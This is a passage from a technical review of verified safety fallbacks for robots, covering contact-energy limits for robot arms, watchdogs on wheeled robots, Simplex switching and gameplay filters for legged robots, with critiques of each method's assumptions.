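A shield that always stops the arm in time also stops it for many contacts that would do no harm. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) therefore changes the specification to let the arm touch a person. Its SARA shield allows contact if the arm's kinetic energy on contact is low enough for the body part touched and the shape of the tool.

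Energy limits depend heavily on whether the person can move away. A robot arm that hits a hand in open space pushes it aside, but if the hand is lying on a table, the arm squeezes it against the surface. If the system can't distinguish these cases, its designers have to assume that any contact could clamp the person.

The shield looks for two kinds of clamping, between the arm and a fixed surface and between two links of the arm itself. For a fixed surface, it can rule out clamping in any of three ways:

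- The person cannot reach the surface in the time considered.
- The gap between the arm and the surface stays wider than the body part.
- Every point on the arm is moving away from the surface.

The last test must cover the whole link, because its tip can move away from a table while the elbow end comes down on it. If two hands could be in the same gap, the shield treats them as one thicker body part.

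The arm may continue if, at every moment until the end of its fail-safe trajectory, it cannot reach the person, or it can do so only with an energy below the relevant limit. Otherwise it brakes. These are some of the limits for a hand and a face, in joules:

| Shape of the tool | Hand, clamped | Hand, free to move | Face, clamped | Face, free to move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
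| Wedge | 0.05 | 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Edge | 0.02 | 0.375 | 0.02 | 0.11 |

In one test, the arm had an effective mass of 4.26 kg at the point of contact. At that mass, an edged tool could touch a free hand at about 0.42 m/s but would have to slow to just under 0.1 m/s if it might clamp the hand.

The table's energy limit for a wedge striking a free hand is four times the limit for a blunt surface. The blunt limits come from ISO and aim to prevent pain, while the wedge limit comes from experiments on skin injury. The table therefore uses two definitions of harm, and a worker might reasonably object to having weaker protection against the sharper tool.

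### How much more work gets done

Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tasks each, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, for three minutes at a time. They then simulated how a Schunk LWA 4P arm would have moved beside these people under different safety rules. The table shows how much of its planned path the arm completed with a blunt tool, compared with an arm that ignored people.

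| Safety rule | Path completed | Proved safe under the paper's assumptions? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the base | 6.8% | Yes |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | No |
| Stop at the last possible moment, as in the 2022 shield | 59.2% | Yes |
| Slow to 0.25 m/s if anyone is within 0.73 m of the base | 64.5% | No |
| SARA shield, with every contact treated as clamping | 82.3% | Yes |
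| SARA shield, with clamping treated separately | 92.6% | Yes |

The fixed zone is the easiest rule to explain but almost useless for close work. The two rules with a 0.25 m/s limit fail because that speed is not safe for every tool. At 0.25 m/s, a mass of 4.26 kg has 0.13 J of kinetic energy, more than six times the limit for an edge against a clamped hand.

The arm stood still during the recordings, so people might have behaved differently beside a moving one. But tests on the real arm gave similar results. It completed 93.7% of the path with the SARA shield and 55.9% with the older stopping shield.

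The researchers used instruments instead of people for the collision tests. They clamped a force gauge 100 times, with four tool shapes and settings for five body parts, and no reading exceeded its limit. They also let the arm strike a pendulum 145 times at different speeds, and the pendulum's energy never exceeded the limit set for the arm. The pendulum measures only the energy it receives, so it can understate the arm's energy. In a perfectly elastic collision, the lightest pendulum would have received about two thirds of the arm's energy, but the heavier ones would have received nearly all of it, and they stayed within the limits too.

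### What the proof takes for granted

The SARA shield assumes that people approach at no more than 1.6 m/s, although the 2022 shield used 2 m/s and both papers cite the same edition of ISO 13855. It also makes an assumption that is harder to accept, that nobody moves into a painful contact, so it counts only the arm's own speed. If the arm moves at the permitted 0.42 m/s and a worker stumbles towards it with a hand moving at 1.6 m/s, they meet at about 2 m/s. This is almost five times the speed in the calculation, and the energy of a collision grows with the square of the speed. Most force-limiting methods make the same assumption, but it excludes a kind of accident that fallbacks ought to handle.

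Clamping detection needs a map of every surface that could trap somebody. If a worker leaves a crate beside the arm, the map is wrong and the shield may treat a clamping contact as a free one. A wrong map also contributed to the Cruise crash. A factory is far easier to control than a city, but somebody still has to keep crates away from the arm or update the map.

The proof also covers only the initial impact. ISO distinguishes a transient phase, the first half second of contact, from the steady squeezing that may follow. SARA limits the impact, but a separate reaction handles the squeezing and needs its own safety argument. In the tests, this reaction used a force sensor on the tool and responded within 100 ms.

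### Sharp tools, children and patients

Sharp tools are a problem for both the standard and the shield. Thumm and colleagues cite experiments in which ISO's limits were too high to prevent skin damage when an edged tool clamped a hand. Their own limits are lower, but they depend on human skin behaving like the animal dew claws used in such experiments. The shield must also be set for the tool on the arm. If somebody replaces a rubber gripper with a screwdriver without changing the setting, the arm may carry far too much energy.

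When a robot arm holds a knife, keeping people away from the blade is more convincing than a low energy limit. *Safely and autonomously cutting meat with a collaborative robot arm* confines the arm to a region above the cutting board, away from the people who place the meat, and also requires a means of stopping it immediately.

The pain measurements came from healthy adults, and DGUV warns that the results "cannot readily be transferred to sick people". In the industrial standard, Part 1 excludes medical and healthcare robots, and Part 2 excludes any place where "the public or non-working adults have access" (ISO, 2025). A hospital or a family that buys an industrial arm therefore cannot rely on compliance with the standard.

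ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016) suggests that the principles of ISO/TS 15066 may be useful for other robots. It is doubtful that the numerical limits would also be useful. At a workbench, a child's face could be at the height of an adult's forearm. SARA's limit for a blunt contact is 1.3 J for the forearm but 0.11 J for the face, and even the face limit was not chosen with children in mind.

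### What the owner, the worker and the inspector want

Suppose a worker reaches for a screw while a robot arm is moving towards the same spot. The factory's owner would like the arm to slow down only as much as necessary and keep working. But according to *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, installers typically set an arm's speed for the worst collision possible at that workplace, so the arm moves slowly even when nobody is near.

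Some stops protect nobody because, as Himmelsbach and colleagues point out, ordinary sensors react to a delivery vehicle as they would to a person. The researchers propose using thermal cameras to tell the two apart and shortening the stopping distance for vehicles. This would save the owner time, but clothing hides much of a person's body heat, and the shorter distance would put a worker at risk if the software mistook them for a vehicle.

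The worker also has reasons to dislike needless stops, especially if they make a shift longer or lead colleagues to disable the sensors. DGUV (2019) sees an advantage in collaborative robots here because they leave the work area open, which gives people less reason to bypass guards. But an arm that rushes towards a worker's face and brakes at the last moment can be frightening even if it never makes contact. Neither of ISO's definitions limits that fear directly, so an owner who cares about it may have to run the arm more slowly than the proof allows.

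An inspector can check a fixed zone with little more than a tape measure and a stopping test. DGUV's research institute has developed a device that imitates the human body for measuring impacts. SARA's guarantee requires much more evidence because it also depends on the tracking error, the map, the tool setting and the software. Machine Design notes that the 2025 standard specifies more than 20 safety functions, while the 2011 edition had only a few, so inspectors have more requirements to check against.

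In the EU, following the standard is a voluntary way to meet the law on machinery. Once the EU has cited the standard in its Official Journal, following it counts as evidence of compliance, according to the annex reproduced by the Slovak standards office (ÚNMS SR, 2025). A company may use another method, but must then show for itself that it complies. This favours simple rules over better ones that are harder to inspect.

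The three interests conflict most clearly if the arm has trapped the worker's hand. The owner might prefer a category 2 stop, so that production can resume quickly. An inspector may prefer the power off and the brakes locked, because the arm then cannot move unexpectedly. But locked brakes can keep the hand trapped, and the worker needs the arm to back away or be easy to push aside. If a specification only requires the arm to stop, the arm could meet it while still trapping the hand.

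## Verified watchdogs on wheeled robots and test vehicles

The shields in the previous section guard an arm fixed in place, but engineers also put such supervisors on robots that drive. A *watchdog* here is a separate program that contains the switch and the fallback controller and can overrule the robot's other software.

In *Safe-ROS*, Manchester researchers Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) built a verified watchdog for a robot that inspects nuclear waste stores, a four-wheeled AgileX Scout Mini. The robot runs the Robot Operating System (ROS), widely used software that passes messages between a robot's parts. ROS's navigation packages are mostly unverified and work with estimates that are sometimes wrong. The researchers left these packages in charge of normal driving and added a small program that can only stop the robot.

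### From a hazard to a formula

The requirement came from an earlier hazard analysis of routine inspections at a UK nuclear site, but its wording changed before it was applied to the robot.

| Stage | The requirement at that stage |
|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | The robot keeps a safe distance from obstacles |
| Rule for the watchdog | When the robot detects an obstacle within 5 cm, it stops immediately |
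| Temporal logic | G( too_close → F stopped ) |
| Property for the proof | Whenever the watchdog believes the robot is too close, it eventually believes the robot has stopped |

Benjumea and colleagues replaced "immediately" with "eventually" because their model checker, a tool that explores every possible run of a program, cannot express explicit times. A robot that stopped an hour later would therefore satisfy the formula. They acknowledge this and leave real-time checks to future work.

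The property uses the word "believes" because the watchdog is an agent program, which stores facts as beliefs and acts on them according to plans. Its only plan is to send a stop signal when the belief "too close" appears and then add the belief "stopped". The program adds "stopped" without checking a sensor on the wheels, so the property could be true while the robot kept rolling.

The 5 cm rule also lacks a speed limit, which it needs. If the lidar scans ten times a second, a robot at 0.5 m/s covers 5 cm between scans, so it could be just over 5 cm from an obstacle at one scan and touching it at the next. At that scan rate, a robot that brakes at 2 m/s² would have to stay below about 0.3 m/s to be sure of stopping in time.

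### Two proofs and a test drive

The model checker confirmed the property, using a simple stand-in for the lidar and the outside world. In the published listing, the stand-in generates only the belief "stopped", at random, and never "too close". Unless other code supplies "too close", the check never covered the case the rule is about, and any watchdog would have passed. Deleting the watchdog's only plan and repeating the check would show whether this happened, much as Selvaraj and colleagues deleted the fallback from their braking model.

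The second proof concerns a small program that passes velocity commands from the navigation software to the motors. The researchers wrote it in Python and modelled its logic in Dafny, a programming language with an automatic prover. Dafny verified that the model outputs zero velocity while a stop request from the watchdog is in force and otherwise outputs the command it received.

No proof connects the model to the Python program, and the two seem to differ in when they let the robot move again. According to the paper, the program resumes forwarding once no new stop signals arrive, whereas the model waits for a message that cancels the stop.

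Benjumea and colleagues then tested the whole system. In a simulated waste store, the robot had to visit three inspection points and return. In a laboratory, it drove among cones and barrels, some of which the researchers moved during the run, and it stopped every time it detected an obstacle within the limit. These tests exercised the motors and message delays, which neither proof covers, but only in the situations the researchers tried.

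The step from sensor reading to estimated distance also lacks a proof. The published code compares the smallest lidar reading with 5 cm, but a lidar measures from its own position. If it sits 30 cm behind the robot's front edge, it reads 35 cm when the gap is 5 cm. Some other part of the software has to correct for this offset, or the rule will not work as worded.

### What the safety argument still lacks

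Benjumea and colleagues call Safe-ROS a proof of concept and write that a full safety argument must also define safe states, recovery procedures and fault tolerance.

Standing still is not always safe, because the robot may have stopped beside something hazardous. While a stop request is in force, the program between the controller and the motors replaces every command with zero, including a command to reverse. A robot that has stopped 4 cm from a waste drum therefore cannot back away until somebody or something cancels the request. If a person has to enter the room to cancel it, they are exposed to the hazard that the robot was meant to keep them away from.

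The watchdog and the navigation software share a computer and a lidar, so one failure could disable both. The researchers intend to separate them in a final version. They also say the proof does not cover perception errors, late messages or unreliable motors. They have not shown how the safety of the whole robot follows from its two parts.

They concede that a simple hardware cut-off could do the watchdog's present job. The case for software is that a later version could drive the robot back to a door using stored waypoints. But that fallback would need the robot's position, which currently comes from the unverified navigation software.

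### Safety as the site defines it

RSS and the Munich method define safety by what road users may expect of each other, because strangers share public roads. A nuclear site has one operator, which can decide who enters a room, where the drums stand and how fast a robot may drive, but must also satisfy a regulator. A definition based on blame would be of little use to the operator or the regulator, because a torn drum contaminates the room just as badly even if a worker was at fault for leaving it in the wrong place.

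The operator can make some assumptions easier to keep by barring people from the store during an inspection or limiting the robot to a speed at which 5 cm is enough. Benjumea and colleagues chose that distance for a prototype, and the operator of a working site would have to justify it. A working site also requires stricter evidence than a research robot does, and site operators or regulators would have to accept the verification tools themselves before anyone used the robot there.

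### Why watchdogs take over without need

In the simulated store, the Safe-ROS watchdog stopped the robot so often that the researchers changed the navigation settings to keep its paths further from obstacles. It still intervened several times. Some of these stops may have prevented a collision, but a watchdog also stops robots that would not have hit anything. In the Munich commuter recordings, more than half of the failed checks were false alarms.

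In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022) compare the Simplex architecture to a driving instructor's car with two sets of controls. A switch that never lets the main controller drive is perfectly safe but not very useful, like an instructor who never lets the student steer. For their one-tenth-scale racing car, the switch computes every position the car could reach over a short time and hands over to the fallback if this set touches an obstacle or the same kind of set for another car. They assume that the other car keeps its speed and direction, which prevents many needless takeovers but means the guarantee no longer covers an opponent that swerves.

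A switch that relies on a precomputed recoverable region can take over needlessly because it treats every state not proved safe as unsafe. The braking car in the first section needed its fallback to act at 11.4 m. If a cautious analysis could prove only that 14 m was enough, every takeover between those distances would be unnecessary. The region can be too small because the computed reachable sets are larger than the real ones, because the analysis started from only a few states, or because the fallback handles some states badly.

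Whether needless takeovers matter depends on their consequences. *RESCUE* (2026) evaluates monitors for robots that a neural network controls using images and instructions, and judges each alarm together with the action that follows it. An alarm is useful only if an intervention can still work and, given how common failures are, is better than carrying on.

Suppose a monitor catches 80% of failures and raises a false alarm in 10% of good runs. Each stop takes a minute, and each failure wastes ten. If 5 runs in 100 fail, the monitor saves 40 minutes and loses 13.5 to stops. If only 1 run in 200 fails, it saves 4 minutes per 100 runs and loses more than 10. All 262 failures in the *RESCUE* simulations were tasks that ran out of time, but when a failure could injure someone, many more needless stops are worth accepting.

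### Extending the region during the drive

Maderbacher and colleagues in Graz reduce needless takeovers by proving more states safe while the system runs. They explain the method with a quantity x that must stay between −3 and 8. In each control cycle, x either rises by 2 or falls by 1, and the main controller is meant to keep x as high as possible.

The first analysis starts with x between 0 and 1. From there, the fallback keeps x between −1 and 2, so that range is the first recoverable region. When the main controller proposes moving x from 2 to 4, the program checks what the fallback would do at 4. The fallback would bring x back down, so the program adds 4 to the region.

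At 6, the check fails because the fallback would let x keep rising past 8. The program then searches for a *patch*, a short series of commands that leads back into the known region. Here, two steps down are enough. This patch extends the region to 6, and a second patch extends it to 8. Earlier proofs remain valid because the program adds a state only if the fallback, together with any patches, keeps the system safe from there.

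On the simulated racetracks, the fallback steered the car to the centre line and stopped it. To avoid a separate proof for every position, the program tried to verify a box of states around each new state. The table shows the effect of the box's size over 7.5 laps, or 15,000 control cycles, starting with no verified region.

| Box size | Successful extensions | Fallback takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2,945 | 123 |
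| 0.5 | 1,329 | 142 |
| 0.75 | 1,133 | 189 |
| 1.0 | 803 | 268 |

A larger box covers more states with one proof but is more likely to contain an unsafe state, which makes the whole proof fail. Even with the largest box, the fallback took over in fewer than 2% of cycles.

In runs of ten laps, most of the proofs came in the first lap. Later laps needed about 40 proofs each, because the car never returned to exactly the same position. Maderbacher and colleagues expect the number to reach zero eventually. Because new positions can require new proofs, the region fits the way one main controller drives, and a software update that changed the car's racing line would probably require many more.

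For repairs on the track, the program tried patches with two turns. It allowed 12 headings for each turn and four durations for the first, which gives 576 candidates per state. The large number of candidates helps explain why ten laps took hours to simulate.

Extending the region without repairs is much faster, but a moving car still can't wait most of a second for a proof. The fallback can take over in the meantime, and the car can use the finished proof the next time it reaches that state. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) instead prepares much of the information at design time, which leaves less to compute on board.

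### Neural networks on a pendulum and a rover

In *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) tested fallbacks for two neural-network controllers. In both systems, software called a hypervisor divides one computer into two isolated parts. The neural network runs in one part. The switch and fallback run in the other, and only that part can command the motors. This isolation protects the fallback from faults and attacks in the network's software, a protection Safe-ROS does not yet provide. A hardware failure could still affect both parts.

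| | Pendulum | Rover |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Quanser rotary pendulum | AgileX Scout Mini, the same model as in Safe-ROS |
| Task | Keep the pole upright | Drive about 20 m along a corridor with two turns |
| Fallback | A simple linear controller | Limits the speed to 1.5 m/s, then 1 m/s, then stops |
| Switching rule | Take over when an instability index reaches 1, hand back below 0.1 | Three zones, based on the distance to obstacles ahead and to the sides |
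| Control cycle | 4 ms | 100 ms |

The pendulum's index is 0 when the pole is upright and still, and 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable region. The wide gap between the two thresholds prevents rapid switching between the network and the fallback. When somebody pushed the pendulum hard, the fallback took over, steadied it and returned control to the network.

The switch checks only the present state, although Nesti and colleagues note that a guarantee requires predicting the next one. For the braking car, checking only the present state would mean leaving out the extra 1.4 m that allows for what can happen between checks. They omitted the prediction because computing time was limited and the estimated region is much smaller than the real one, and the omission never caused a problem in their experiments. The small estimate was therefore useful here, and anyone who extended the region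 as the Graz team does would have to add the prediction.

The slowest measured exchange between the two parts, including the network's calculation, took 3.98 ms of the available 4 ms. If the network's answer arrives late, the switch can detect this and use the fallback.

The researchers set the rover's zones by experiment because its wheels slip on the corridor floor. They drove it towards a wall at close to its top speed of about 3 m/s, and the zones stopped it before a collision. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it, the switch triggered a stop within 100 ms. After such a stop, even one caused by a false alarm, the network cannot drive again until a person gives permission.

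Nesti and colleagues kept the side zones small because the corridor is about 2 m wide and larger zones would have caused many needless stops. They argued that the smaller zones were sufficient because the network never commands more than 1 m/s. But that argument makes the fallback's safety depend on the main controller, a dependence the Simplex architecture is supposed to avoid.

A simulated cyberattack broke that assumption by doubling the network's speed commands. The rover weaved more, and the fallback slowed it when it came too close to the walls. The rover reached the end without a collision or a safety stop. This is encouraging, but one successful run is weak evidence that the side zones are large enough at 2 m/s.

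Neither team proved that its Scout Mini always stops in time. The Safe-ROS proofs cover the stop command but not the stopping distance. Nesti and colleagues studied the stopping distance only through tests. A proof like the braking car's could show that the robot stops in time, but it would need a minimum braking rate that holds even when the wheels slip.

### An aircraft fallback on a small car

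*A Safety Fallback Controller for Improved Collision Avoidance* (Genin, Dietrich and colleagues, 2023) describes a one-fifth-scale car whose fallback controller derives from the team's earlier work on aircraft. The main controller gives each possible path a single score that combines smoothness, progress and distance from obstacles, so good progress can outweigh a dangerously small gap. The fallback takes over in a critical state, when only some of the car's possible actions still guarantee that it can avoid collisions later.

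Members of the Johns Hopkins group had worked on proofs for ACAS X, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) describes the assumptions of one of these proofs, which took hundreds of hours of manual work. The proof represents each aircraft's safety zone as a flat cylinder. Several assumptions had to change for the car.

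| | ACAS X proof | One-fifth-scale car |
|---|---|---|
| Others nearby | One oncoming aircraft | Pedestrians and other vehicles |
| Their movement | Constant vertical speed, and constant horizontal speed relative to one's own aircraft | Uncertain |
| Way out | Climb or descend | Steer or change speed |
| Who carries it out | The pilot, on the system's advice | The fallback controller |

Constant speed is a reasonable approximation for an aircraft over a short encounter, but not for a pedestrian, who can stop or turn within a step. Aircraft are not fully predictable either, and *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) models an encounter between aircraft as a game because two pilots who see the situation differently may choose manoeuvres that interfere with each other.

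*Provably Safe Controller Synthesis Using Safety Proofs as Building Blocks*, by Kouskoulas, Schmidt and colleagues, describes another controller the group had built. It chooses among sequences of actions and stays safe indefinitely if its model's assumptions hold. A car has an advantage here because it can stop and stay where it is.

Genin and colleagues tested the fallback on the small car and in simulation. It significantly reduced collisions in demanding simulated scenarios. The proof rules out collisions under its assumptions, so any remaining collisions would indicate a mismatch between the simulation and the model or an error in the software.

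### Taking over later

The Graz method delays takeovers by proving more states safe. *Conformal Recovery-Deadline Certificates*, a June 2026 proposal, also delays them, but under a statistical guarantee, and it keeps a verified backstop. The recovery deadline is the last moment at which the fallback can still succeed.

Geng and colleagues used conformal prediction to bound perception errors. The same method can bound how far the estimated deadline falls after the real one. If engineers make each estimate earlier by a 95% bound, the takeover has at least a 95% chance of coming in time under the same conditions as the recorded runs.

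A 5% chance of intervening late would be unacceptable without the backstop. But a backstop with the same fallback and the same cautious region would take over as early as before, so nothing would be gained by waiting. The backstop has to be able to act later, for example by using a harsher manoeuvre. A robot moving at 1 m/s needs 1 m to stop gently at 0.5 m/s² but only 25 cm to stop hard at 2 m/s². The statistical rule could determine when the gentle stop begins, and a verified rule could trigger the hard stop if the gentle one began too late. A wrong estimate would then cause a jolt, and perhaps a spilled load, but not a collision.

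*Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) delays takeover without relying on statistics. Its method leaves the main controller's commands unchanged as long as a certified switch to a recovery controller is still possible, and it calculates how much time remains for that switch. Many safety filters instead alter the commands near the edge of a safe set. Only the recovery controller needs an accurate model, but that accuracy matters a great deal because a later takeover leaves less room for wheels that slip more than the model predicts.

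## Legged robots: when cutting the power is not safe

The wheeled robots in the previous section could end any emergency by stopping their motors, because they stay upright without power. A walking robot stays upright only while its motors keep correcting its balance. An emergency stop that cuts the power (a category 0 stop) makes the robot collapse or topple, possibly onto whoever pressed the button.

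If a 70 kg robot falls and its centre of mass drops by 0.7 m, the fall releases about 480 J (70 × 9.81 × 0.7). The SARA shield for robot arms allows 0.49 J for a blunt contact with a hand, roughly a thousandth of that. Most of the energy would go into the floor and the robot's frame, but even 1% of it would be ten times the limit for the hand.

A falling robot also sweeps through a large area. If a 1.7 m robot toppled stiffly, like a pole hinged at its feet, its head would land at about 7 m/s. From a 10° lean, the fall would take about a second. To be sure of staying clear, somebody walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s would have to be more than 3.3 m away when it began to fall, compared with 0.99 m for the robot arm in the earlier example.

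A legged robot's last resort usually depends on the battery, the motors, the joint sensors and some balancing software, whereas a car's needs little more than working brakes. Engineers normally design an emergency stop on the assumption that the parts the robot depends on may have failed.

### Standards for machines that balance

Existing standards leave a gap for legged robots. According to a project proposal published by BSI, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, ISO 10218 does not deal with the risks of a robot that moves around, and the standard for service robots does not cover factories. Companies were already using such machines at their sites.

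ISO is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, to fill the gap. It applies to industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", which ISO defines as robots that need active control to stay balanced and may become unstable without power. These include robots on two legs, four legs or balancing wheels. The text reached the end of the working draft stage in June 2025, and a year later committee members were reviewing a committee draft. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the work, gives a three-year timeline from July 2025 in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), so publication is unlikely before mid-2028. The German standards body DIN began a project in March 2026 to adopt the standard in Germany and Europe.

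The draft covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. It leaves out any use in nuclear environments and robots that rely entirely on an operator to control their speed and direction, although a fall by one of these robots is just as dangerous. A second part will cover installation.

*A Pathway Study For Future Humanoid Standards* (2025), from an IEEE study group on humanoids, covers classification, stability and interaction with people at length. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, the group's chair, Prather, ranks stability as the first safety concern. He proposes to classify robots by what they can do, where they work and what risks they create, rather than by whether they look human. Organisations such as ASTM, IEEE and NIST would define how to measure stability, and separate safety standards would cover behaviour. Stability measurements would help buyers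 compare robots, but knowing the strongest push a robot withstands, for example, would not show them what happens when it falls.

### Stand, step, crouch or fall

Until the standard is finished, the simplest protection is to keep people out of the robot's reach. When people have to be close, engineers can choose among four fallbacks, each of which depends on a different feature of the surroundings.

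| Fallback | Floor | Load | People nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still | Firm, with enough grip for every foot | Light enough and close enough to the body | Nobody pushes harder than the stance can resist |
| Step to recover balance | Solid and free where the foot will land | Does not get in the way of the legs | Nobody's foot is in that spot |
| Crouch or sit | Can support the robot in its new posture | Fits between the robot and the floor | Nobody has a hand or foot underneath |
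| Fall in a chosen direction | No stairs or drop on that side | Will not burst or fly off | The robot knows where everyone is, and they stay clear for about a second |

Carrying a load can bring the robot much closer to tipping over. If the 70 kg robot holds a 15 kg box 40 cm in front of its centre of mass, the combined centre of mass is about 7 cm further forward. If the robot's toes are only 12 cm ahead of its own centre of mass, the box removes more than half of its margin against tipping forward, even without a push.

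A robot can recover from stronger pushes by taking a step. In the simplest model of a walking robot, if the centre of mass is 0.9 m above the floor and a shove sets it moving at 1 m/s, the robot must step about 30 cm to regain its balance. But it has only a fraction of a second to find a clear place to put its foot, and it could injure a bystander by stepping on theirs.

Crouching is the best default when there is time. If the robot lowers itself by 0.4 m under power, only 0.3 m of the 0.7 m drop remains, and a fall from there releases 206 J. That is still far above any contact limit, but a robot that has settled completely can lose power safely. Boston Dynamics' software for its four-legged robot Spot offers one emergency stop that cuts motor power at once and another that lets the robot settle first.

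A planned fall is the last resort, and many specifications do not allow for it. If a specification forbids every fall, a slow fall into empty space counts as the same failure as a fall onto a child, so a fallback designed to meet that specification is not required to choose the less harmful fall.

### Thirty-six variables and sixteen combinations of feet

Describing a four-legged robot's motion takes six numbers for the position and orientation of its body and twelve for its joints. Each of these also has a speed, which makes 36 state variables, compared with two for the braking car. If each variable were divided into 100 steps, a table of the kind used in automatic synthesis would have 10⁷² cells.

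*Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the largest recoverable region can be computed on a grid for models with at most five or six variables. An accurate model of a drone needs 12, and walking robots need 30 to 50.

The equations also change whenever a foot touches or leaves the ground. A four-legged robot can have its feet on the ground in 16 combinations, and a proof has to cover each one and the impacts when feet land. The forces at each contact depend on the ground's grip and softness, which the robot often cannot measure until it has put its weight on the foot.

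Earlier safety filters for legged robots avoided most of this by using simplified models. Such a model may be accurate near a steady walk, but a hard shove takes the robot outside the range where the model applies, just when the fallback is most needed.

### Playing out the next three seconds

Nguyen and colleagues at Princeton and Google DeepMind kept all 36 variables but did without a formal proof of safety. Their *gameplay filter* uses a neural network as the fallback, and the switch tests it by simulating a contest against an opponent.

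They first trained two networks against each other in a physics simulator. The first controls the robot's legs and tries to prevent a fall, meaning that any part other than a foot touches the ground. The second, the adversary, pushes anywhere on the robot's body, in any direction, with up to 50 N, about the weight of 5 kg. The first network wins if it brings the robot to a low, almost motionless stance on all four feet, where a simple controller can hold it.

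On the real robot, the switch runs this contest about three and a half times a second:

1. It copies the robot's estimated state into the simulator.
2. It simulates the main controller's proposed action, followed by the fallback, for up to three seconds. The adversary attacks throughout.
3. If the simulated robot reaches the low stance without falling, the main controller stays in command. Otherwise the fallback takes over.

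The gameplay filter applies the usual Simplex test, but a Simplex proof covers every disturbance the model allows. The filter simulates only one sequence of pushes, which the adversary chooses to be as bad as possible. One simulation is fast enough to run on a single processor core.

Requiring the robot to reach the low stance makes a large difference, because a switch that only checks that the robot has not fallen within the simulated time will miss a fall that comes just afterwards. In simulation, a switch of this kind with a short look-ahead caused more falls than using no filter. With the stance requirement, shortening the look-ahead made the fallback take over more often, but the robot never fell in that test.

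### Tugs on a rope

The researchers tested the filter on a Ghost Robotics S40 by pulling the robot with a rope while it walked to a goal. They also had it cross a strip with a slope and two foam mounds, although the training used only flat ground. They compared the gameplay filter with a simpler one, in which a neural network directly estimates how safe the situation is, and with the walking controller with no filter.

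| Result on the S40 | Gameplay filter | Simpler filter | No filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rope runs without a fall | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Tugs withstood | 53 of 56 | 22 of 28 | 6 of 16 |
| Tugs withstood, up to about 55 N | 33 of 35 | 10 of 15 | 1 of 5 |
| Uneven-ground runs without a fall | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Average time of those runs | 41 s | 34 s | 16 s |

In the runs where the S40 fell despite the gameplay filter, the lowest peak force was 52.7 N, just above the 50 N used in training. The filter controlled the robot for less than a fifth of the time, but on uneven ground the robot took two and a half times as long with the filter as without it.

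On a second robot, the Unitree Go2, the filter prevented a fall in 8 of 10 runs, including all 5 in which the tugs stayed within 50 N. It also withstood one tug of 215 N. The filter had less of an advantage on this robot, since the manufacturer's walking controller stayed up in 7 of 10 runs, also including all 5 within the limit. A person pulled the rope by hand, so the tugs varied between runs, and a difference of one run in ten is little evidence that the filter works better.

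Training against an opponent has a clearer benefit. The network trained this way withstood pulls of 100 to 150 N, depending on the direction. A network trained against random pushes withstood only 43 to 72 N, because random pushes rarely include the worst push.

### What the filter guarantees

Nguyen and colleagues argue that engineers should promise safety for every condition within a stated limit. They think a robot should withstand every push up to 50 N, including the worst case, just as a lift is certified for all loads up to 300 kg, not 95% of them. This is a good standard, and the filter does not meet it.

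They tested it by training a new adversary for each controller to find its weaknesses, then simulating 1,000 contests for each pairing. With the gameplay filter, the robot stayed up in 84 to 89% of contests against random pushes but in only 3% against the adversary trained to beat it. The adversary inside the filter had therefore not learned the worst attacks, which tests with random pushes alone would not have revealed.

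The only guarantee is that if the simulated robot falls, the simulated pushes are a permitted sequence that would make the fallback fail after the proposed action. The alarm is then justified, at least for the robot as modelled in the simulator. The switch also hands control to the fallback when the simulated robot stays up but does not reach the low stance in time, and those takeovers lack this justification.

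If the simulated robot wins, that does not show it would win against other pushes, yet the main controller keeps command in this case. The usual induction therefore fails at its most important step. Nguyen and colleagues accept this and write that the method should not be relied on alone in a system where a failure would be catastrophic.

The filter also has no cameras, so it can't detect whether a person is standing where the robot is about to put a foot. One of its learned reactions is to spring into a wide stance, and the robot could kick someone while regaining its balance and still meet the specification.

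### Better training and a stricter goal

*MAGICS* (2024) improved the training method, and with the new fallback a Go2 stayed upright throughout a 25-second test despite pulls that peaked above 120 N. According to *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), this training converges to a *local minimax* solution, in which neither network can do better by changing slightly. That is a theoretical advance over the 2024 filter, but a very different adversary could still defeat the fallback.

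*Winning a Won Game* (2026) changed the specification to require that the robot reach its target safely and stay safe afterwards. A Go2 had to jump across a 25 cm gap, and the researchers separately measured whether it avoided failure, whether it reached the far side, and whether it landed safely and stayed safe. A robot that refuses to jump meets the first criterion, and one that crosses and then falls over meets the second. A filter trained only to reach the far side safely often got across, but its goal did not require the robot to stay upright after landing. The new filter, which had that requirement, succeeded significantly more often.

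### Proving a neural network safe with a certificate

One way to prove a neural-network fallback safe is to train a second function, called a *certificate*, along with it. Barrier functions are one kind. Another is a *Lyapunov function*, which works like a measure of energy. It must be zero at the target state, such as standing still, positive everywhere else, and fall at every step. Then every state where the function is below a certain value leads to the target.

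Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how to check this by computer. Write V(x) for the function's value in state x, and suppose it must fall by at least 10% per step. For every state x in a box around the target, one of two things has to be true:

- V(x) is at or above a limit ρ, so the proof makes no claim about x.
- The next state is still in the box, and its value is at most 0.9·V(x).

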